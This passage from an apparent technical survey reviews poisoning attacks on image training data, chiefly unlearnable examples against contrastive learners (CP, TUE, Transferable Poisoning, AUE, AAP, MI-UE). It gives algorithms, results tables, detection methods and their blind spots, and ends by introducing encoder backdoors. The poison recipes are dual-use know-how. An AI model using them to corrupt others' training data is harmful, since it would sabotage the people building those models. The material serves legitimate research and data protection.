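Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose a different explanation. They take a network trained on poisoned images and compare its features $Z$ for a clean image with its features $Z'$ for the poisoned copy. The mutual information between them is

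$$I(Z;Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

It is zero if knowing $Z$ does not help predict $Z'$, and grows as the two become more closely related. If the network recognises a dog by its shape, the clean and poisoned features should have much in common, but if it uses only the noise, the clean features are little help in predicting the poisoned ones.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long feature vectors, so Zhu, Miao and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimate the information in each projection with histograms, and average the results. They do this within each class to measure whether the features still distinguish, for example, one dog from another.

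Their figures for nine poisons on CIFAR-10 are below. Information loss is relative to clean training data, for which the estimate was 0.71. Random noise causes a loss of about 0.04.

| Poison | Separability, noise (%) | Separability, images (%) | Information lost | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 99.3 | 99.4 | 0.07 | 24.2 |
| Neural tangent attack | 99.9 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 23.1 |
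| Robust error-minimising | 93.0 | 81.5 | 0.08 | 22.9 |
| Autoregressive | 42.1 | 48.1 | 0.15 | 17.4 |
| Stable error-minimising | 96.7 | 83.0 | 0.14 | 14.8 |
| Game-theoretic | 98.9 | 99.6 | 0.12 | 12.0 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.10 | 11.3 |
| Error-maximising | 86.5 | 57.0 | 0.13 | 11.2 |
| Mutual-information attack | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.22 | 10.0 |

Zhu, Miao and colleagues rank the poisons by how much they reduce accuracy and compare this ranking with rankings by three other measures. The rank correlation is 0.03 for the separability of the noise, 0.28 for the separability of the images and 0.78 for the loss of mutual information.

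The comparison somewhat favors mutual information. Its correlation of 0.78 includes random noise as a tenth case, which is easy to rank because it has almost no effect, while the other two correlations use only the nine poisons. On those nine, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70. It drops to 0.57 without the last poison in the table, which Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed to reduce mutual information. All nine poisons are highly effective, so the correlations describe fairly small differences between successful attacks and do not show whether separability helps an attack succeed.

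Results for networks of different depth are a more serious problem for the linear account. Error-minimising noise lowers a linear classifier's clean test accuracy by only 7 points, from 39.1% to 32.1%, but it lowers a two-layer network's by 24 points and a ResNet-18's by 70. If the noise worked only because a linear classifier can separate it by class, the linear classifier should have lost much more accuracy. The loss of mutual information also grows with depth, from 0.04 for the linear classifier to 0.07 for the ResNet-18. Zhu, Miao and colleagues reason that a linear classifier works directly on the pixels, where the budget limits how much the noise can change, while a deep network can amplify the change from layer to layer.

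They also reduced the information deliberately by adding a mutual-information term to error-minimising noise. This more than doubled the loss of information and cut the victim's accuracy from 24.2% to 15.6%. The experiment is better evidence than the correlations, although the extra term may also have lowered accuracy by changing the noise in other ways.

Their own attack reduces the information by drawing the poisoned features of each class together. Within a class,

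$$I(Z;Z') = H(Z') - H(Z'\mid Z)$$

where $H(Z')$ is the entropy of the poisoned features, a measure of their spread, and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the clean features are known. If the network gives all poisoned dogs almost the same features, these features cannot say much about which dog is in the picture. Zhu, Miao and colleagues also prove, under Gaussian assumptions, an upper bound on clean test error that rises as mutual information falls. A higher upper bound permits more errors but does not force the network to make them.

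One of their results does not fit the account well. In adversarial training, the victim trains on images that it keeps altering to raise its own loss. Error-minimising noise then lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points, yet mutual information drops by 0.073, almost the same as in ordinary training, where accuracy falls by 70 points. Some of the drop under adversarial training comes from noise of any kind, since random noise alone accounts for 0.052. Even so, similar drops in mutual information can accompany very different drops in accuracy.

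These measurements come from supervised victims, so they do not show whether the account applies to CP. It could in principle, because the definition does not require labels. But CP would have to lower the information in a different way. Sample-wise CP helps SimCLR tell images of the same class apart, so pulling the features of those images together would work against the contrastive loss. The information could instead fall because the features depend on each image's noise and not on its content.

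### Poisons made with a linear classifier

Another result from 2026 supports the linear account. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, make supervised poisons with a linear classifier and no deep network at all:

1. Train a linear classifier $f$ on the clean images, then fix its weights.
2. Start with random noise $\delta$ for each image.
3. Adjust $\delta$ by signed gradient steps within the 8/255 budget to lower
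$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(\delta),y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(f(x-\delta),u)$$
where $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\lambda = 0.9$.
4. Release $x-\delta$.

The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ makes the label predictable from the noise. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the classifier's prediction for the released image is from a uniform guess, and lowering it makes it harder for the linear classifier to identify the class. Subtracting $\delta$ serves both purposes because it cancels linear evidence for the right class and leaves a pattern that a new network can learn to associate with the label.

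The method takes less than one minute on a GPU for CIFAR-10, compared with more than 15 hours for robust error-minimising noise. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 66.0% to 2.3%. Liu, Chen and Zhang also report that several older poisons make deep networks behave more like linear ones, though their designers did not intend this. They suggest this may be how unlearnable examples work in general.

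This is compatible with the autoregressive counterexample, because linearly readable noise can be enough to ruin a deep network even if other kinds of noise can do the same. But separability does not guarantee that a poison works. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested random class-wise noise that made CIFAR-10 perfectly separable. It reduced a ResNet-18 to 11.0% accuracy, but a DenseNet-121 trained on the same images still reached 80.6%. The linear test leaves out the random crops and flips used in training, which Yu and colleagues found can disable noise that varies from pixel to pixel. How easily a victim learns the noise under its own augmentations probably matters more than whether a linear classifier can separate it.

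### Detection with simple networks

A scraper can use separability to check whether someone has poisoned a dataset. Zhu, Yu and Gao train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the suspect images and treat the dataset as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The linear classifier detects most supervised poisons but misses autoregressive noise, which the two-layer network also detects. Neither detects CP, because its training accuracies of 47.5% and 56.9% are almost the same as those of clean data.

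The 70% threshold suits the three clean datasets that Zhu, Yu and Gao tested, none of which scored above 58%. It would raise false alarms on easier datasets such as MNIST, where a linear classifier recognizes about 92% of the handwritten digits with no poison present.

Their other detector does catch CP. It adds half the full pixel range to every value in the training images, trains a ResNet-18 on them, and tests it on held-out images from the same dataset without the added brightness. The network classifies only 42.1% of the test images correctly when the training data is clean, but 78.3% when it is poisoned with CP. Subtracting half the range instead gives 49.1% for clean data and 81.3% for CP.

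It is unclear what the detector picks up. CP noise may carry some class information that a deep network can read and simple ones cannot. Alternatively, the noise may lead the network to rely on fine detail in the pictures, which a uniform change in brightness leaves intact. Ren and colleagues measured high supervised accuracy, so the network probably does not depend mainly on the noise in ordinary training.

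The simple-network test fails even on supervised poisons when the images are strongly augmented. When Zhu, Yu and Gao applied the crops, colour shifts and greyscale conversion used in contrastive learning, the two-layer network fitted 27.4% of clean images and 27.3% of images with robust error-minimising noise. Anyone scraping images should therefore run the test before augmenting them.

All these detectors also need labels, which someone collecting images for contrastive pretraining may not have. That person could label a sample and run the brightness test on it, but the sample would have to be large enough to train a ResNet-18.

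## Poisons that work across training algorithms

A data owner must choose a training algorithm to compute contrastive poison (CP), but cannot know which one a scraper will use. The scraper might also label the images and train an ordinary classifier. Poison made for one algorithm can be nearly harmless to another, so researchers have looked for noise that works against several.

### Transfer among contrastive algorithms

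He, Zha and Katabi made CP for CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, then trained all three algorithms on each poisoned dataset. The table gives clean-probe accuracy in percent. Without poison, each algorithm reaches about 92%.

| Noise | Made with | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise | SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Sample-wise | MoCo | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| Sample-wise | BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
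| Class-wise | SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Class-wise | MoCo | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Class-wise | BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Sample-wise noise made with SimCLR does the most damage to SimCLR, but BYOL still reaches 85.4% accuracy on the poisoned data. Class-wise noise does less damage at its strongest but transfers much better between algorithms. When it is made with BYOL, all three algorithms end up near 60%. He, Zha and Katabi suggest that sample-wise noise can fit one algorithm too closely. Class-wise noise is probably less prone to this because each pattern has to work on thousands of different pictures.

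Sample-wise noise also transfers better from MoCo or BYOL to SimCLR than the other way. Noise made with MoCo or BYOL lowers SimCLR's accuracy to 55% or 65%, while noise made with SimCLR leaves MoCo and BYOL above 80%. This fits He, Zha and Katabi's explanation that noise for MoCo and BYOL has to work on two different networks, and noise for SimCLR on only one. Noise that matches across two networks will usually match within one, but the reverse need not hold. For example, if the features of the noise change quickly as the encoder trains, they can agree within SimCLR at every step and still disagree between the encoder and its delayed copy in MoCo or BYOL.

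On this basis, He, Zha and Katabi conclude that algorithms with a momentum encoder are more robust. Their class-wise results do not fit that conclusion well, because BYOL has the lowest accuracy in all three rows. Two later papers repeated the sample-wise tests and added SimSiam. In each cell below, the first number comes from Liu, Backes and Zhang and the second from Wang, Zhu and Gao.

| Sample-wise CP made with | SimCLR | SimSiam | MoCo | BYOL |
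|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 38.7 / 38.7 | 39.1 / 29.2 | 78.7 / 69.3 | 87.3 / 79.5 |
| MoCo | 44.9 / 53.7 | 50.2 / 47.1 | 44.8 / 47.9 | 72.8 / 56.8 |
| BYOL | 47.2 / 39.3 | 33.0 / 37.9 | 38.4 / 32.7 | 53.8 / 41.8 |

The first row supports the momentum explanation. BYOL and SimSiam both use a predictor and no negatives, but only BYOL has a momentum encoder. Noise made with SimCLR cuts SimSiam's accuracy to 39.1% or less but leaves BYOL's at 79.5% or more. The lack of negatives therefore cannot explain why BYOL resists the noise.

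MoCo resists noise made with SimCLR, but noise made with BYOL leaves it 7 to 9 points below SimCLR in both papers. Liu, Backes and Zhang also found that MoCo scored lower than SimCLR under BYOL-made noise on CIFAR-100, at 7.3% against 10.2%. Error-maximising noise can also leave MoCo below SimCLR. In Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests on CIFAR-10, the untargeted version reduced MoCo to 31.5% and SimCLR only to 41.5%.

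One possible reason is that MoCo's momentum encoder lags behind its main encoder by only about a tenth as long as BYOL's does, so MoCo's two networks are probably more alike. Nobody has tested this by changing the delay alone. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a momentum encoder helps against noise made without one, but may help little when the owner makes the noise with a momentum encoder and carries the gradient through both branches.

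### Worst-case accuracy

A scraper who can try several algorithms will want to keep the best result. Wang, Zhu and Gao therefore judge an attack by its worst-case accuracy, the highest accuracy that any of the victim's algorithms reaches on clean test images. If $\mathcal{A}_k(\delta)$ is the model that algorithm $k$ produces from data with noise $\delta$, the owner's problem is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\ \text{accuracy}\left(\mathcal{A}_k(\delta)\right)$$

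If four algorithms reach 10% accuracy after training on the poisoned data and a fifth reaches 90%, the attack's worst-case accuracy is 90%. The average is 26%, which makes the data look well protected even though one algorithm can still learn from it.

The measure assumes that the scraper can tell which model is best. To do that, the scraper needs some clean labelled images, because a model can be accurate on held-out poisoned images but fail on clean ones. This requirement is somewhat at odds with Wang, Zhu and Gao's other assumption, that the scraper has only poisoned data for the linear probe. A few hundred clean test images might be enough to choose a model, and an owner would be unwise to assume the scraper lacks them.

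Wang, Zhu and Gao take the maximum over supervised training, SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. Liu, Backes and Zhang add a sixth algorithm, supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat all images of a class as matches for each other. Error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 cut ordinary supervised accuracy to 18.5%, but supervised contrastive learning still reached 89.0%. Since both methods use labels, something else must explain the difference, and the strong augmentations of contrastive training are the obvious candidate.

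By this measure, sample-wise CP is a very poor attack. It leaves supervised accuracy at about 94% on CIFAR-10, so a scraper who labels the images loses almost no accuracy. There are four main ways to make the poison work against supervised training too, and all of them need labels.

### Class-wise CP

The simplest way to make a poison work across training algorithms is to use the class-wise version of CP. A supervised network can identify the class directly from its ten patterns, and He, Zha and Katabi found that supervised accuracy fell to between 10.0% and 10.2%, whichever contrastive algorithm they used to make the noise. When they used BYOL, the highest accuracy a victim could get by choosing among supervised training, SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL was 61.8%.

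Class-wise contrastive poisoning (CP) adds the same perturbation to every image in a class. Its result is close to those of several later attacks, and He, Zha and Katabi measured it with a probe trained on clean data, which often gives the victim higher accuracy than a probe trained on poisoned data. Later papers mostly leave class-wise CP out of their comparisons because a victim can estimate the shared perturbation by averaging the images in a class. The attacks described next give each image its own perturbation.

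### TUE: a penalty on overlapping classes

Ren and colleagues keep the contrastive loss and add a term that sorts the noise by class. They call the result Transferable Unlearnable Examples, or TUE. For each class $k$, let $c_k$ be the average of its perturbations and $\sigma_k$ the average distance from those perturbations to $c_k$. For two classes, let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between $c_i$ and $c_j$. With $C$ classes, the penalty is

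$$\mathcal{L}_{S} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

It is small when the perturbations of each class lie close together and far from those of other classes. It does not include the images themselves.

Some rough numbers show how much the penalty asks for. Suppose every perturbation has length one:

- If the perturbations are random, with 5,000 per class, the class averages nearly cancel out and lie only about 0.02 apart. The ratio is about $2/0.02 = 100$.
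- If perturbations of the same class have a cosine similarity of 0.123, the value reported for supervised error-minimising noise, the averages lie about 0.50 apart and each $\sigma_k$ is about 0.94. The ratio is about 3.8.
- If all perturbations of a class are identical, every $\sigma_k$ is zero and so is the ratio.

A linear classifier can already separate error-minimising noise almost perfectly, so the penalty continues to change the noise well after it is separable. Fully minimising the penalty would turn sample-wise noise into class-wise noise. The contrastive loss prevents a complete change, because a signal unique to each image also helps SimCLR.

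The owner solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(\theta,\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S(\delta)$$

by alternating as in CP. Encoder updates lower only the contrastive loss, since $\mathcal{L}_S$ does not depend on the encoder, and noise updates lower both terms. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In Ren and colleagues' pictures of the finished noise, each perturbation combines a pattern typical of its class with detail of its own.

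The table compares TUE with CP when the victim and the owner use the same contrastive algorithm. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, from Ren and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Supervised, CP | Supervised, TUE | Contrastive, CP | Contrastive, TUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.9 | 10.7 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| MoCo | 92.6 | 10.1 | 44.2 | 63.4 |
| SimSiam | 93.5 | 10.0 | 30.4 | 35.6 |

The penalty reduces supervised accuracy to chance, but it also reduces the damage to SimCLR and SimSiam by about five points and the damage to MoCo by 19 points.

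Because much of the noise depends only on the class, the owner can reuse it on other datasets. Ren and colleagues transferred TUE noise made with SimCLR from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, pairing each CIFAR-10 class with a digit. A supervised network trained on the result classified 9.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 27.6% for error-minimising noise transferred the same way. If the new dataset has more images, the owner can mix two perturbations $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ from the same class to make a new one, $\alpha\delta_i + (1-\alpha)\delta_j$. If it has more classes, the owner can mix perturbations from different classes. These tests used only supervised networks, so it is unclear whether the transferred noise would also harm contrastive learning.

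TUE's noise does not transfer reliably from one contrastive algorithm to another. When the owner made the noise with SimCLR, BYOL still reached 88.3% accuracy in Liu, Backes and Zhang's tests and 79.5% in Wang, Zhu and Gao's. Supervised contrastive learning reached 84.2%. Making the noise with MoCo helps, as it does for CP, and lowered the owner's worst case in Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests to 60.1%.

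### Transferable Poisoning: two losses on one backbone

Liu, Backes and Zhang deal with both kinds of transfer. For the contrastive part, they avoid committing to SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL by optimising alignment and uniformity directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(v^a,v^b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(v^a)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(v^b)\right)$$

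where $v^a$ and $v^b$ are the two sets of augmented views. This loss needs no queue of negatives and no momentum encoder, so the noise cannot adapt to the peculiarities of either. Noise made this way transferred better among the contrastive algorithms than CP made with any one of them.

To hit supervised training as well, they alternate between this loss and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Both losses share one backbone network, and each has its own final layer. One round goes as follows:

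1. Update the backbone and the contrastive layer to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ on the poisoned images.
2. Update the noise to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, clipping it to the budget.
3. Update the backbone and the classification layer to lower cross-entropy on the poisoned images.
4. Update the noise to lower cross-entropy, again clipping it.

The method, Transferable Poisoning, repeats this for 300 rounds. Liu, Backes and Zhang also tried several simpler ways of combining supervised and contrastive noise. Comparing the method with these shows what the shared backbone contributes. The figures are percent accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the worst case includes supervised contrastive learning.

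| Way of combining the noise | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two finished poisons, each with half the budget | 16.0 | 63.7 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| Add two full-strength poisons and clip the sum | 16.5 | 47.3 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| Alternate, with a separate network for each loss | 17.7 | 50.5 | 58.2 | 84.1 |
| Alternate, with error-maximising supervised noise | 6.0 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
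| Transferable Poisoning | 37.3 | 35.4 | 38.6 | 41.7 |

Simply adding two poisons together fails badly. Liu, Backes and Zhang think this is because each poison acts like random noise added to the other when the owner computes them on unrelated networks. The supervised poison still works after mixing, but the contrastive poison becomes weaker. Error-maximising noise does better than the other alternatives but still interferes, they think because it raises a loss while the contrastive noise lowers one.

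Sharing the backbone weakens the poison against supervised training, where accuracy is about 20 points higher than with separate networks. The owner's worst case still improves, because supervised training is no longer the scraper's weakest option and accuracy is between 15.6% and 41.7% for all six algorithms. An owner who cannot predict which algorithm the scraper will use benefits more from this even protection than from very low accuracy on one algorithm.

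The balance between contrastive and supervised noise steps matters more than their total number. When each loss got the same number of steps, from three to nine, the worst case stayed between 41.5% and 42.5%. Cutting only the contrastive steps from five to three raised it to 48.1%. Cutting only the supervised steps raised it to 43.6% and made the noise less harmful to contrastive victims. Liu, Backes and Zhang point out that the linear probe is itself a supervised learner, so the supervised part of the noise also contributes to the damage to those victims. Giving alignment two or three times the weight of uniformity lowered the worst case slightly, to about 39%.

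The noise also works on network architectures other than the one used to generate it. Liu, Backes and Zhang generated it with a ResNet-18 and trained four other architectures on the poisoned data. No combination of architecture and algorithm exceeded 44.9% accuracy.

### AUE and AAP: supervised losses with contrastive augmentations

Wang, Zhu and Gao drop the contrastive loss altogether. They call their augmented error-minimising noise "augmented unlearnable examples", or AUE, and compute it by solving

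$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\pi}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}\left(\pi(x+\delta),y;f\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}$ is the supervised loss of the classifier $f$, and $\pi$ is a random augmentation of the kind used in contrastive training. The owner carries gradients through $\pi$, as in CP.

Augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) applies the same augmentations to error-maximising noise. The owner trains a classifier on strongly augmented clean images and freezes its weights. The owner then uses it to compute adversarial examples in 250 small steps, drawing a new augmentation at each step. The targeted version moves each image's features towards the next class in the list, while the untargeted version only moves them away from the correct class.

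#### Why a supervised loss can stand in for a contrastive one

The method is based on the observation that supervised training with strong augmentations also makes a network better at the contrastive task. Wang, Zhu and Gao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels and contrastive augmentations, saving it at intervals. They computed the cross-entropy loss and the contrastive loss, InfoNCE, of each saved network on the training set, and found that InfoNCE fell as cross-entropy fell.

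To classify an image correctly under every augmentation, a network has to give all the image's views the same label, which tends to bring their features together. It also has to keep different classes apart, and most negatives in contrastive learning come from other classes. Noise that makes this classification task easy should therefore make much of the contrastive task easy too. Consistent with this, SimCLR's training loss was much lower on images with AUE noise than on images with ordinary error-minimising noise.

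The strength of the augmentations largely determines the effect on contrastive victims. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.6 cut SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 52.4%, while supervised accuracy rose slightly. Wang, Zhu and Gao chose 0.6 for CIFAR-10 because stronger augmentation could weaken the attack, probably by making the noise harder to optimise. On CIFAR-100 they used the full strength of 1, and SimCLR's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 13.6%.

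The gain is smaller for AAP because error-maximising noise already harms contrastive learners. On CIFAR-10, stronger augmentation lowered SimCLR's accuracy under the targeted attack from 48.4% to 39.1%. Under the untargeted attack, it lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 41.5% to 32.3% but raised supervised accuracy from 9.6% to 29.7%.

#### A bound for a toy network

Wang, Zhu and Gao also prove a version of the link between the losses for a very simple case. The network consists of a feature extractor $g$, which outputs $n$-dimensional unit vectors, and a linear layer $Wz+b$. There are $n$ equally common classes, so $W$ is square. Its largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_n > 0$, limit how much it can stretch or shrink a vector.

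The supervised loss is the squared distance between the network's output and a vector with a 1 for the right class and zeros elsewhere, divided by $n$. Call its average $E$. The contrastive loss has a single negative $x^-$ and a temperature of 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \log\left(1+\frac{e^{g(x)^\top g(x^-)}}{e^{g(x)^\top g(x^+)}}\right)$$

The proof has four steps:

1. If $E$ is small, the outputs for nearly all views lie close to the vector for their class.
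2. Two views of one image have the same class, so their outputs lie close together. Since $W$ cannot shrink distances by more than a factor of $\sigma_n$, their features lie close together too.
3. The vectors for two different classes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Since $W$ cannot stretch distances by more than a factor of $\sigma_1$, the features of images from different classes must lie some distance apart.
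4. Positive pairs therefore have high similarity and most negatives have lower similarity, which limits the contrastive loss.

Writing $s = 2n\sqrt{E}$ and assuming $s<1$, the argument gives this limit when averaged over whether the negative comes from the same class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\left(1+e^{s/\sigma_n^2}\right)+\frac{n-1}{n}\log\left(1+e^{\,s/\sigma_n^2-(1-\sqrt{s})^2/\sigma_1^2}\right)$$

The limit applies to draws in which the outputs are close to their class vectors, which happens with probability at least $1-4\sqrt{E}$. The limit falls as $E$ falls.

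The first version of the paper, from February 2024, defines the contrastive loss with the fraction upside down. The positive pair is on top, so lowering the loss would push matching views apart. The proof uses the correct fraction. The final bound in that version also omits the exponentials and has $\sigma_n$ where step 2 requires $\sigma_n^2$. The formula above corrects both errors, and a lower supervised loss still means a lower limit on the contrastive loss.

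The bound is very loose. Suppose there are ten classes and $W$ is the identity matrix, so both singular values are 1. A network that cannot distinguish the positive from the negative has a contrastive loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and one that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an $E$ of only 0.09. Even at $E = 0.0001$, the upper bound on the contrastive loss is 0.66, barely better than guessing. It falls to 0.43 at $E = 0.000001$ and approaches 0.35 as $E$ goes to zero.

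Even then, the term for negatives of the same class stays at $\log 2$. A perfect classifier may give every dog the same features, and picking the matching dog from identical features is no better than chance. The supervised objective therefore doesn't directly push the noise to help the victim tell images of one class apart, which may be why CP still does more damage to SimCLR than AUE does on CIFAR-10.

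#### Other victims and smaller budgets

Wang, Zhu and Gao tested two training methods that mix supervised and contrastive ideas. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of supervised contrastive learning fell from 94.6% to 31.5% with AUE and 24.7% with targeted AAP. FixMatch, which learned from only 4,000 labelled images and its own high-confidence predictions on the rest, fell from 95.7% to 30.0% with AUE and 18.7% with targeted AAP. The noise is therefore effective even when the victim has labels for only a small part of the data.

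As the budget shrinks, the effect on contrastive victims weakens much sooner than on supervised ones. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Budget | AUE, supervised | AUE, SimCLR | Targeted AAP, supervised | Targeted AAP, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 34.5 | 84.8 | 50.7 | 87.0 |
| 4/255 | 28.5 | 70.1 | 19.7 | 66.6 |
| 6/255 | 26.8 | 59.4 | 12.3 | 51.1 |
| 8/255 | 18.9 | 52.4 | 9.2 | 39.1 |

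An owner who wants fainter noise could lower the noise budget to 4/255 if supervised training were the only concern. SimCLR would still reach about 70% accuracy at that level, so protecting against both kinds of training requires nearly the full budget.

### Worst-case accuracy and generation time compared

The next table gives worst-case accuracy in percent and the time needed to poison one of the CIFAR datasets on a single RTX 3090. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

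| Attack | CIFAR-10, Wang, Zhu and Gao | CIFAR-10, Liu, Backes and Zhang | CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhu and Gao | CIFAR-100, Liu, Backes and Zhang | Hours, Wang, Zhu and Gao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP, made with SimCLR | 94.5 | 94.2 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 48 |
| TUE, made with SimCLR | 79.5 | 88.3 | 40.6 | 68.5 | – |
| TUE, made with MoCo | 60.1 | – | 22.3 | – | 8.5 |
| Transferable Poisoning | 61.8 | 41.7 | 27.0 | 16.5 | 16 |
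| Error-maximising, targeted | 53.8 | 76.7 | 28.8 | 29.0 | – |
| Error-maximising, self-ensemble | 42.8 | – | 28.4 | – | – |
| AUE | 58.2 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 63.2 | 2.7 |
| AAP, targeted | 43.3 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 2.2 |
| AAP, untargeted | 35.5 | 54.5 | – | – | 2.2 |

Each team found its own attacks to be the strongest, so the ranking of the leading attacks is unsettled. Part of the difference comes from which training algorithms each team tested. The 54.5% for untargeted AAP comes from supervised contrastive learning, and would be 41.6% without it. The choice of algorithms cannot explain the two CIFAR-100 results for AUE, because BYOL alone reached 63.2% in one paper and 19.2% in the other. Targeted AAP is the most consistent of the new attacks. Its figures differ between the papers by about five points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on CIFAR-100.

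The table omits a worst case of 41.8% that Wang, Zhu and Gao report for CP made with BYOL on CIFAR-10. That figure depends on a supervised accuracy of 11.0%, but Liu, Backes and Zhang measured 93.7% for the same combination, and supervised training still reached 74.7% in Wang, Zhu and Gao's own CIFAR-100 test. The 41.8% is therefore a doubtful guide to what sample-wise CP can do.

On larger images, both teams find that an attack designed for several algorithms can come much closer to full protection:

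| Dataset | Attack | Worst case (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | Transferable Poisoning | 4.6 | Liu, Backes and Zhang |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | AUE | 28.5 | Liu, Backes and Zhang |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | AUE | 11.7 | Wang, Zhu and Gao |
| Mini-ImageNet, 100 classes | Transferable Poisoning | 9.3 | Liu, Backes and Zhang |
| Mini-ImageNet, 100 classes | AUE | 56.8 | Liu, Backes and Zhang |
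| Mini-ImageNet, 100 classes | AUE | 20.4 | Wang, Zhu and Gao |
| ImageNet-100 | AUE | 7.5 | Wang, Zhu and Gao |
| ImageNet-100 | AAP, targeted | 24.8 | Wang, Zhu and Gao |

AUE's ImageNet-100 result is especially strong because the images are 224 pixels wide and a model trained on clean images reaches 77.8%. Wang, Zhu and Gao found that AUE works better than AAP on datasets with more classes and larger images, while AAP works better on CIFAR-10.

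These figures come from probes trained on poisoned data. A probe trained on clean data recovers some of the accuracy that AUE and AAP remove, so a scraper with some clean labelled pictures could get higher accuracy from an encoder poisoned with AUE than the table shows.

AUE and AAP have the clearest advantage in generation time. AUE is about three times as fast as TUE, six times as fast as Transferable Poisoning and 18 times as fast as CP. It trains its reference network for 60 passes through the data, in batches of 128, and needs less memory because cross-entropy does not compare every image with every other. On one A800 processor, AUE took 12 hours to poison ImageNet-100 and AAP took 10. An owner with a steady stream of new images would probably choose one of these two, even if Transferable Poisoning were somewhat stronger.

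### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, Zhu, Miao and colleagues published MI-UE, the supervised attack that they based on their mutual-information account. If $z_j$ is the feature vector of poisoned image $j$ and $y_j$ its class, the main part of the MI-UE loss for that image is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j}e^{z_j^\top z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}e^{z_j^\top z_k/\tau}}\right)$$

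The loss resembles InfoNCE with all images of the same class as positives. Lowering it draws the poisoned features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. A smaller term penalises the distance between features. The data owner alternates between updating the noise to lower this loss and training a network on the poisoned images with ordinary cross-entropy.

The main term produces nearly all of MI-UE's effect. A supervised victim on CIFAR-10 reached 10.0% accuracy with both terms, 10.1% without the distance term and 51.7% without the main term. The noise also transfers to a vision transformer, whose design is very different from a ResNet's. The transformer reached 15.5% accuracy, compared with 35.5% on images with TUE noise. Generating MI-UE noise for a CIFAR dataset takes about 3.6 hours, roughly one and a half times as long as generating error-minimising noise.

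Minimizing the loss favors noise that makes images of one class more alike, so it does not directly help a contrastively trained victim model tell those images apart. As with AUE, the effect on such a model probably depends on whether the noise remains after strong augmentation.

The 2024 attack by Huang, Styborski and colleagues builds on CUDA, a class-wise blurring method that needs no network to compute and already works to some extent against both supervised and contrastive training. They aimed to make it more effective against contrastive learners and to ease the trade-off between that effectiveness and image quality.

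More recent work considers a victim who starts from an encoder pretrained on clean images. Wang, Ni and colleagues showed in experiments with fixed early layers how much protection such an encoder removes, and they attribute the loss to noise that does not resemble the statistics of natural images. Layers trained on photographs respond to edges, textures and other regular structure, and filter out patterns that lack it. The researchers therefore shape the noise so that the early layers respond to it as they do to image content and pass it on to the later layers, where it can mislead training. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, this method protected data better than earlier attacks across several ways of training and finetuning.

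*When Priors Backfire* (2026) also addresses the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining, and *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) extends the goal from working across training algorithms to working across tasks. A pretrained encoder may be a harder problem for a data owner than an unknown contrastive algorithm, because CP and its successors damage the encoder while it learns its features, and a scraper who downloads a good encoder can skip most of that stage.

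## Targeted attacks that use the alignment of two crops

Anyone who downloads a pretrained encoder has to trust the images it was trained on. A few hundred altered images among a hundred thousand can give an encoder a hidden fault without reducing its ordinary accuracy. A targeted poisoning attack is meant to make classifiers built on the encoder misclassify one particular image, while a backdoor attack is meant to make them assign a chosen class to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The attacker is an outsider who posts altered images online, and the victim may be a company that collects them in good faith.

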